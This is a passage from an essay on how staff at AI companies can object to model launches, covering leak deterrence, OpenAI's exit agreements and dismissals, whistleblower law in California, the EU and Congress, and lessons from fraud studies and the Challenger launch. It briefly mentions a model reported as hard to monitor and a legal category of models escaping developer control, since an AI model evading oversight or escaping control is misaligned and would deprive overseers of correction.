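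Staff who object to a company's internal use of an AI model have less outside help than those who object to a launch. Internal use has no launch date for reporters to ask about and no customers who could cancel, and few people outside the company know about it. OpenAI and Anthropic have let outside assessors see some of it. For the rest, the public may depend on a leak or on the company's own account.

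### Whether the fear of leaks makes companies more careful

Leaks work poorly as an explicit threat, because an employee who threatens to leak gives up anonymity, and the company can cut off their access or dismiss them. The risk of a leak can still deter executives through anticipated reaction, if they consider how a decision would look in a newspaper and choose a more cautious one.

Suppose 200 employees can read a warning about a model, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it if executives ignore it (these figures are invented). If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If a leak would cost the company $300 million, the expected loss from ignoring the warning is about $260 million, so executives should prefer a delay that costs $100 million. If only 20 people can read the warning, the chance of a leak falls to 18% and the expected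 loss to about $55 million, so executives should launch on time.

The company in this example can protect itself by delaying the model or by showing the warning to fewer people. Restricting who sees the warning may have almost no downside for the company.

Chris Baker, a lawyer who won a $27 million settlement for Google employees over confidentiality agreements, told the Post that employers sometimes fear leaks more than lawsuits, so they risk using unlawful contracts. If Baker is right, fear of leaks can lead companies to silence staff rather than make products safer. The OpenAI emails are also evidence that leaks are not a strong deterrent, because the company's executives still put the release schedule first after two damaging stories about rushed testing of GPT-4o and o3. Fear of leaks may have prevented worse decisions that outsiders never heard about, but there is no direct evidence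 of this.

When companies restrict information, staff find it harder to object internally. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details about safety procedures were "very siloed" even within the company, and that it was never clear what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept its promises. Employees who don't know what the company promised can't warn executives that it is about to break a commitment. It is unclear whether OpenAI restricted these details because of leaks, but the effect on staff is the same.

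Fear of leaks can also change what people write down. A researcher may soften an email that could end up in a newspaper, and an executive may prefer to answer by phone. Colleagues may become even more careful after dismissals like those of three OpenAI researchers who the company said had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Reviewers and directors then have a poorer record of who objected and why.

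### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies also have good reasons to limit access. In October 2026, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room at the company (US Department of Justice, 2026, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*). AsiaOne reports that he had also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives might meet Saudi ministers. Prosecutors later alleged that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). These are allegations, but they show why a company would worry about any employee who copies documents, since it can't know in advance whether the copies will go to a reporter,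 a competitor or a foreign government.

Trade secrets are another reason for confidentiality. A rival that learned how a company trains its models could avoid a lot of expensive research. Safety documents can be sensitive too, because a report on how testers got past a safeguard would help anyone trying to do the same.

For years, some OpenAI employees told executives and the board that the company made internal information too widely available, according to five people who spoke to Reuters. OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, and anyone with access to it could see the details of many unrelated projects. The repository's size may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI said that it holds much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that the repository does not contain the numerical values that determine how its models behave.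 The company has since restricted access to sensitive work, which answered complaints from staff and so was not simply an attempt to stop dissent.

OpenAI could address both the complaint that too many people could read its code and the complaint that too few could follow its safety procedures. Staff who object to a launch need to know which tests a model failed, what the company had promised and how executives answered earlier objections, but they rarely need the code or training methods. A company can widely share much of what these staff need after removing the technical details, as Anthropic does with its Risk Reports. But executives who fear an embarrassing leak could cite security to withhold a document that contains no secrets.

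## What dissent costs: contracts, dismissals and legal protection

Until May 2024, an OpenAI employee who resigned and then criticised the company risked losing shares they had already earned. The risk of such a loss lowers *p*, the chance that someone who threatens to leave would really go. Contracts determine part of what employees could lose by dissenting. Companies can add to it by dismissing people, and laws against retaliation can reduce it.

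### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees come to own them gradually. Vesting commonly takes four years and starts with a "cliff", a period in which nothing vests. People who leave before the cliff ends get no shares, as Jacob Coxon knew when he left Anthropic. Those who leave later keep their vested shares and lose the rest.

A non-disparagement clause forbids a current or former employee from criticising the company. Employers usually obtain one by offering severance pay, which a departing employee can turn down, but OpenAI used equity that its staff already owned as leverage.

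Vox reported on May 17, 2024 that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a release giving up legal claims against the company. The release also barred them from ever criticizing OpenAI or revealing that this ban existed. Staff who did not sign within 60 days could lose their vested equity. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the occasional sales where they could turn equity into cash.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned that April and refused to sign. He stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Kokotajlo said that was about 85% of his family's wealth. His refusal helped expose the terms, because people who had signed could not mention them.

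Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by a provision he had not known about. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement clauses, except where the company had made the same promise in return. CapEdge reported that Altman said in August that OpenAI had removed both terms.

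The clause may have done harm even though OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity. If people signed and kept quiet because they feared losing their shares, the company had no reason to carry out its threat. Even after OpenAI backed down, former staff still have to keep the company's secrets and still lose any equity that has not vested.

### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. By his account, he shared the memo with board members after a serious security incident, and the company gave him a formal warning. He said OpenAI later told him the memo was a major reason it had fired him instead of warning him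 again.

He said the alleged leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. The company said the concerns he raised internally and with the board did not lead to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security.

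He lost his job shortly before his first shares would have vested. He told Patel that OpenAI had offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed its exit papers, and that he refused so that he could speak freely.

Aschenbrenner acknowledged sharing a document with outsiders, so OpenAI had a possible reason to dismiss him unrelated to the memo. Executives could also have minded the leak more because the memo had annoyed them. The Reuters report on OpenAI's lax internal access partly supports his security complaint but does not help establish why the company fired him.

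### The three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to audit the incident.

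OpenAI first said that the three researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. On October 9 it added that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations.

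The researchers answered in social media posts and in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while he was working on it.
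- **Balesni** had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that people can check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. The letter states that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- **Wang** said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The executive had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

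All three denied giving The Information the material for a September article about how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor. They wrote that the article had undermined their work on the problem.

Another account of the firings had appeared by the end of October. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. On October 29, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman to ask what the researchers had shared and why it justified firing them. They gave him until November 13 to answer and asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

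People can use disappearing messages to conceal a leak, but many use them for ordinary privacy. Better evidence would be the wording of OpenAI's policy at the time, the material the researchers sent, and whether colleagues who had shared similar things kept their jobs. OpenAI has the policy and should know a good deal about what happened to those colleagues.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it did not. METR was among the assessors that OpenAI began hosting in November. The researchers also wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, which is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. An employee who wants to tell an outside assessor about a rushed test can't learn from the case which conversations are allowed.

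None of the three had publicly asked OpenAI to hold back a particular model, so their case is weak evidence that the company punishes people who oppose launches. Ryan Beiermeister's case is more relevant, because OpenAI fired her within weeks of her objecting to a planned product, though it said the firing was unrelated to her objection.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known examples. Companies often keep the amount of computing they use in training secret, so there may have been others.

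SB 53 and California's older whistleblower law protect any employee who reports a suspected violation of SB 53. Only "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1107*). LawAI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could read it more narrowly. Late amendments to the bill reduced the number of people it would protect (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). The law leaves out contractors and outside evaluators, although AI companies often use them to test models.

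**Which dangers.** A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
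- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack of any size does not count if a person directs it with a model's help. A chatbot that contributed to hundreds of suicides would not count either, since each suicide would probably be a separate incident. An employee also has to judge, often from a few days of tests, whether a new kind of risk could kill more than 50 people.

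Under California's SB 53, covered employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The text that FindLaw reproduces bars companies from using contracts to prevent these reports, so an agreement like OpenAI's old one could not lawfully stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general. Reporters and outside evaluators are not on the list, and members of Congress may not count as a federal authority. SB 53 would not have protected Korbak if he had taken a safety warning to METR.

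An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and a court order to stop it. Under the older law, employees need to show only that retaliation was a contributing factor in their dismissal, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024). The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. SB 53 shifts the burden of proof similarly, which would matter a great deal in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's three researchers.

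The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a negligible sum for OpenAI, while breaking other parts of SB 53 can bring a fine of up to $1 million. A lawsuit could cost the company far more, particularly if a court counted the employee's lost shares among the damages, but it would probably end long after the disputed launch.

Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports from covered employees. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly updates to the board. LawAI points out that nothing explicitly forbids a company from trying to identify who made an anonymous report, which may be easy in a team of five.

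SB 53 may not last in its present form, because a bipartisan draft in Congress would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft does include some whistleblower protection of its own.

### The European rules

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since August 2, 2026, it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's AI Office had already opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025.

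The directive covers more people than SB 53. It protects contractors, job applicants, former staff, colleagues who help a whistleblower, and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach that has happened or is very likely to happen. They can report to an authority without first telling the employer. If the employer then dismisses the whistleblower, it must prove that it had another reason.

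Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects some disclosures to the press and the public. A whistleblower can normally go public if an authority has taken no suitable action within three months, or six in some cases. They do not have to wait if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent or obvious danger, or that an authority would probably not deal with the breach.

An employee can report only a suspected breach, but the AI Act imposes broad duties on developers. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them and must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious harm to public health and safety. An evaluator who thinks a company has tested too little may therefore have a breach to report. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine a developer that refuses. California's attorney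 general has no clear power to intervene when nobody has broken the law.

Each member state enforces the directive through its own law, so someone who works in San Francisco would struggle to rely on it. Google DeepMind's headquarters is in London, which is also outside the EU.

### The proposed American law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law, and it sets no threshold of 50 casualties. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. New York already protects private-sector workers who report such dangers, so an evaluator in a New York office has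 broader protection than a colleague in California.

The bill would cover reports made inside the company or to the government. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force retaliation disputes into private arbitration, where the public would not hear about them.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Because Congress passes that bill every year, the amendment has a better chance than a separate bill would. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the bill and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Employees can't rely on the protections until Congress enacts them.

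### What the companies promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tell staff that they may raise concerns without retaliation, but the details differ.

| Company | Where staff can go | What the promise covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, and a channel for concerns about the Preparedness Framework | Suspected breaches of law, company policy or the framework |
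| Anthropic | An anonymous channel with more than one recipient | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Google | Managers, human resources and a general ethics helpline | Breaches of law or of the code of conduct |

Anthropic has made the clearest promise about criticism by former staff. In July 2024 it admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and it allowed the people who had signed them to raise safety concerns. That October it promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that such clauses would not block public warnings about safety.

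None of the three companies offers the protection that the Right to Warn signers wanted for people who go public after other channels have failed. The companies' promises are also weaker than a legal right because each company decides whether an employee followed its policy, as the dispute over OpenAI's three researchers shows.

A company can penalize dissent without breaking such promises. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what its researchers could publish, and that this had a "chilling effect" on work about the risks of AGI. A researcher whose paper is never published suffers a career loss but would find it hard to prove retaliation.

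### An evaluator who sees no broken law

Suppose an evaluator at a large AI company has had five days to test a model. The model gives worrying answers about how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and the evaluator wants three more weeks to find out whether it would help an amateur. Executives read the report, decide the safeguards are good enough and approve the launch. They have followed company procedure, and the evaluator knows of no law they have broken.

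| Action | In California | In the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Report inside the company | Protection if the evaluator reasonably believes there is a catastrophic danger | Protection if the evaluator reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act |
| Complain to an authority | The same, for reports to the attorney general or a federal authority | The same, and the authority may be able to restrict the model |
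| Talk to a reporter | No explicit protection | Protection only if an authority has failed to act, there is imminent or obvious danger, or an authority would be unlikely to help |
| Post in public | No explicit protection | The same as for talking to a reporter |

Under California's SB 53, the evaluator is almost certainly a covered employee, and biological weapons are among the listed dangers. But the evaluator wanted three more weeks because the danger was uncertain. A court might accept the worrying answers as reasonable cause, or it might decide that they showed only a need for more tests. SB 53 would not protect a report about users becoming emotionally dependent on the model.

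The evaluator is in a stronger position if the company has promised a particular test in its published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow these frameworks, so skipping the test is a violation that any employee can report.

In the EU, the evaluator would argue that five days of testing was too little to assess a systemic risk. That argument may be easier to make than the Californian one, because it concerns how the company did its work and requires no estimate of casualties. But the directive has applied to the AI Act for only four months, so courts have had little time to decide how much testing is enough.

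### How costs and protection change a threat

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a researcher has $2 million in vested shares and $3 million in unvested ones. Under OpenAI's old terms, leaving quietly would cost the researcher $3 million, and leaving to criticise the company could cost $5 million. If a rival offered to replace the unvested shares, the researcher could leave quietly at no cost but would still risk $2 million by speaking out. An executive could therefore believe a threat to resign but doubt a threat to resign and publicly explain why. When OpenAI gave up its claim on vested shares, the threat to speak out became nearly as believable as the threat to leave.

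Reducing what critics stand to lose also has a drawback for them. If employees lost nothing by leaving and speaking out, executives would have more reason to fear that they would do it, but outsiders would have less reason to believe their warnings than they had to believe Kokotajlo's and Coxon's.

Laws against retaliation strengthen threats to complain to an authority more than other threats. In California, such a complaint can embarrass a company, but the attorney general may be unable to act on it, so *L*, the company's loss if the employee carries out the threat, may be small. *L* could be larger in the EU, where the Commission can restrict a model's release. Neither system gives safety staff a veto. The protection covers people who report a danger or a breach, so an employee who offers to stay silent in exchange for a delay is in a weaker legal position than one who simply reports.

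These laws do little to protect employees who threaten to resign. Californian employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so an executive who hears such a threat can remove the person before they organise anyone else. Someone who has already made a protected report is harder to dismiss, because the company may have to prove in court that the report was not the reason. Employees considering such a threat would therefore do well to first report their safety concern in writing to a recipient the law recognises.

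Dismissals can also weaken threats by the employees who remain, if the person fired had the lowest threshold in Granovetter's sense, meaning they needed the fewest others to act before acting themselves. The people OpenAI fired in October worked closely with outside evaluators and were prepared to defend themselves in public, so they may have been among the most likely to act first.

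## Surveys, statistical studies and launch decisions in other industries

Too few people have publicly fallen out with an AI company over safety to show how often such companies punish dissent or how often it works. Researchers who study corporate fraud have hundreds of cases. Most have collected data on who exposes wrongdoing and how those people suffer for it. Fewer have tried to measure whether an objection changed a decision in time.

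### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with 2,171 US shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. They kept only cases against large American companies and dropped those that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 alleged frauds. They then read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first exposed it.

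Companies' own boards and managers revealed some of the frauds. Employees revealed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators accounted for 13% each, auditors for about 10% and the SEC for 7%. Employees have an advantage because they come across evidence in their ordinary work, as AI evaluators do.

More than a third of these employees hid their identity. Of those whose names became public, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. That figure could be too high, because it relies on what the employees alleged and retaliation is hard to prove, as Sayidali and colleagues point out about Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal from OpenAI. But the risk for a typical employee may be even higher, because people who expected the worst treatment probably kept quiet.

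Legal protection seems to have made little difference to whether employees exposed fraud, but money apparently did. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, had any effect. People who expose fraud against the American government can collect 15–30% of the money it recovers, which matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. California's SB 53 protects some AI staff from retaliation but offers no reward for reporting.

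A few companies in the sample confessed because a whistleblower was about to expose them, and the researchers credited those cases to the whistleblower. This is a rare attempt to count threats that worked. The researchers could not count cases in which employees stopped a fraud before it became public.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. The cases were not limited to fraud, and a fifth involved safety violations. Employers retaliated in 57–67% of all 30 cases. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report outside the organisation, but more than 80% made their last one there, which suggests that many tried internal channels and gave up on them. The sample is small and includes only famous people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show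 how often reports succeed.

### Whether speaking up changes anything

In *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995), Janet Near and Marcia Miceli call a report effective if the wrongdoing stops within a reasonable time and at least partly because of the report. They expected effectiveness to depend on power, including how credible the whistleblower is and how much the organisation depends on the practice being reported. By that reasoning, an objection to a flagship AI model is unlikely to succeed, because the company depends on its models for revenue.

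The large statistical studies use easier measures, such as penalties. Scarinci Hollenbeck, a law firm, summarises research on 1,133 companies that American authorities pursued for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2012. In the 145 cases that involved whistleblowers, the companies paid roughly $90 million more in penalties than the researchers would otherwise have expected, although whistleblowers may have been drawn to the worst frauds. Whistleblowers often help most after a regulator has begun to investigate, according to ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017). An employee of an AI company can give that kind of help only where an authority is already investigating.

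Internal reports have been harder to study because companies keep them private. For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) obtained nearly two million of them from a company that runs hotlines for more than 1,000 American firms. Firms with more reports went on to face fewer and smaller government fines and fewer major lawsuits. A high number of reports is therefore more likely to mean that managers hear about problems early enough to fix them than that the firm has more problems.

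The effect looks modest. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* describes a 2018 draft of the research, in which a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits and 9.1% lower settlements. Careful managers may also both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, which would mean that the hotline itself had a smaller effect. Only 8.1% of the reports concerned workplace safety, and more than half were about matters such as harassment and discrimination.

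A hotline that receives few reports is therefore not reassuring. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, studied lawsuits by people who had reported fraud against the American government, and found that only half had told their employer first. Whistleblowers were less likely to tell poorly governed companies, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate.

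*Resignation in Protest* (1975), by Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck, found that fewer than a tenth of the senior American officials who resigned between 1900 and 1970 protested publicly. British ministers did so far more often, and they had a better chance of returning to office afterwards. Protesting is easier when it doesn't end a career, and AI researchers may be closer to the British ministers, since Jan Leike had a job at Anthropic within two weeks of criticising OpenAI.

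### Surveys and counts of AI workers

Research on AI workers' protests is much thinner. Haydn Belfield reviewed staff campaigns in 2020, and *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021), by Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, examines a decade of protests. It divides the handling of a harm into three steps: someone identifies it, someone with authority decides what to do about it, and the organisation responds. Workers claim a say in the decision because the technology affects them, because they built it or because they know it well.

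Safety staff have an unusually strong claim to know the technology well, but this gets them heard more easily than it gets them a say in the decision. Both works rely on protests that became public, and neither can give a success rate for objections to launches because nobody knows how many objections there were.

Surveys could reach people who never protested. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. As reasons, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity or vesting.

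These percentages are weak evidence about launch reviews because someone who heard an exaggerated sales claim counts the same as someone who kept quiet about a dangerous test result. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than safety staff at OpenAI or Anthropic, and the results mean little without knowing how many people answered and how the agency found them. The fear of losing equity is at least consistent with OpenAI's old exit terms, which threatened that loss.

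In the same survey, 72% said they would support a memorandum to pause AI capabilities, and many said they would leave for a company with a more honest public position. People are bad at predicting such behaviour. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange demonstrated this in *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), a laboratory study in the Netherlands. An experimenter asked 149 students to write a message urging friends to join a plainly unethical study. The students could also report the study to an ethics committee.

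| | What 149 students did | What 138 others predicted they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the message | 77% | 4% |
| Refused | 14% | 32% |
| Reported the study | 9% | 65% |

The students had no careers or shares at stake, so their situation was very different from that of staff at an AI company. But an executive who knows about such results has reason to discount a survey or petition in which staff say what they would do.

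A better-targeted survey is under way. The nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) designed it with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what concerns staff could raise, what stops them, which channels they know and how companies evaluate reported concerns. Respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for, so AIWI tries to catch impostors with trivial questions that only an insider could answer. AIWI had published no results by early December 2026. Respondents will probably be more interested in whistleblowing than their colleagues, and the most frightened employees may not respond.

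Companies can make this research harder. The Information reported that an unnamed AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* adds that the campaign had asked a company's employees whether they supported internal channels.

For now, the most direct evidence on trust comes from interviews. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, part of that campaign, reports that many current and former staff at leading AI companies did not know, understand or trust their internal reporting systems. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing group may trust their employers less than most staff do. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), however, four companies all answered that they protect people who report in good faith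 without being certain of a violation. Both accounts could be accurate, since employees who have never read a policy won't be encouraged by it to report.

### The night before the Challenger launch

None of these studies follows an objection through a launch decision. The best-documented example of such an objection comes from the space shuttle program. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the launch of Challenger. William Rogers's presidential commission on the accident reconstructed the argument in its report that June.

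Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster. Forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site in Florida to fall well below freezing overnight. On a conference call with NASA, the engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints quickly, and hot gas could escape. The worst sign of a leak so far had come from the coldest launch, a year earlier, when the seals were at 53°F (12°C). Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching below that temperature.

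Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, answered that the evidence was inconclusive because gas had also got past the seals on a launch at 75°F. He objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it.

Thiokol thus had something close to a veto, but its engineers did not. The company's managers asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and Thompson made their case again, with a sketch and photographs of the soot, and got no response. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided without polling the engineers and told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching.

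NASA asked Thiokol to put its recommendation to launch in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, has said that he refused to sign, so a vice-president in Utah signed instead. The NASA officials who gave the final approval did not know about the argument over whether to launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven crew members.

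The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer". In terms of the earlier inequality, the managers could see what they might lose with NASA by delaying the launch. They faced no comparable loss from ignoring the engineers, who had not threatened to resign or tell anyone. With about twelve hours left before launch, the engineers would have needed to prepare any threat beforehand.

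Lund later testified that NASA had seemed to want proof that the boosters would fail, whereas in earlier reviews Thiokol had needed to prove that they would work. Engineers with uncertain evidence could have stopped the launch only under the earlier standard. Whether an AI evaluator gets three more weeks of tests also depends on which standard executives apply. If they require proof of danger before they will wait, an unfinished test counts in favour of the launch.

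The engineers also had stronger evidence than they showed. The discussion that evening concentrated on flights with damaged seals, and those had occurred at both low and high temperatures. The commission added the undamaged flights. All four launches at 63°F or below had shown damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300:

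(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

Looking only at failures had hidden the pattern. Beri and Baker's list has much the same problem, because it includes only successful whistleblowers and so can't show what makes a report succeed.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a more sympathetic account of the managers in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Over several years, NASA and Thiokol had come to treat damaged seals as an acceptable risk, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. The managers followed their usual rules, which demanded quantitative evidence, and the engineers' case did not meet that standard. On this view, the engineers needed a rule, written before anyone was under pressure to launch, that treated doubt as a reason to wait. Greater courage from any one of them would not have helped much.

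Disclosure came too late to stop the Challenger launch, but it affected what followed. In February, McDonald told a closed session of the commission that Thiokol had first recommended against launching, and Boisjoly handed over documents, including a 1985 memo that warned of a catastrophe. Investigators would probably have identified the failed joint from photographs and wreckage anyway, but that evidence would not have shown that managers had overruled the people who understood the joint.

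Thiokol moved McDonald and Boisjoly to lesser roles. After members of the commission and Congress protested, it put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly went on leave and never returned to his job. NASA did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. It created a safety office that reported directly to the head of the agency.

These reforms did not last as well as their designers had hoped. In January 2003, NASA engineers asked for photographs of possible damage to the shuttle Columbia while it was in orbit, and managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. The board that investigated saw similarities to Challenger in how NASA had handled the engineers' doubts.

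### A formal right to an answer

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, gives its staff a procedure for disagreements like the one at Thiokol. An employee who thinks the agency is making a technical mistake can file a "differing professional opinion". Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains how it works:

1. A panel of three reviews the case. Its members should know the subject and, ideally, work outside the objector's chain of command.
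2. The objector can stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case.
3. If the decision doesn't satisfy the objector, they can appeal.

Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes such a resolution channel from a reporting channel, which only makes sure leaders hear about the disagreement. The State Department's Dissent Channel is closer to a reporting channel. In 2016, 51 diplomats used it to call for military strikes against the Syrian government, but President Obama did not change his policy. By this standard, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is mostly a reporting channel, since leadership can decide without it.

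Staff at the US nuclear regulator have a right to an answer when they dissent, but they can't block the decision they object to. Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued in 2013 that the reactors should shut down until their owner showed that they could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his view the following year, and the plant kept running throughout.

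In the early 1990s Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the agency, objected with partial success to a rule that let plants keep using cracked steam generator tubes. An expert panel reported in 2001 that the rule could stay, but that several of his concerns deserved more research.

Hopenfeld's case took about a decade. Two cases are too few to show how often the procedure changes a decision, and agreement with objectors would be a poor measure of its value anyway, because some objections are wrong. The procedure does create a record and force someone outside the chain of command to consider the argument, and Thiokol's engineers had neither. But Hastings-Woodhouse notes that fear of retaliation has deterred staff at government agencies from using dissent channels, and that retaliation has occasionally followed even though most agencies forbid it.

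### What carries over to AI launches

| | Corporate fraud | Challenger | An AI launch |
|---|---|---|---|
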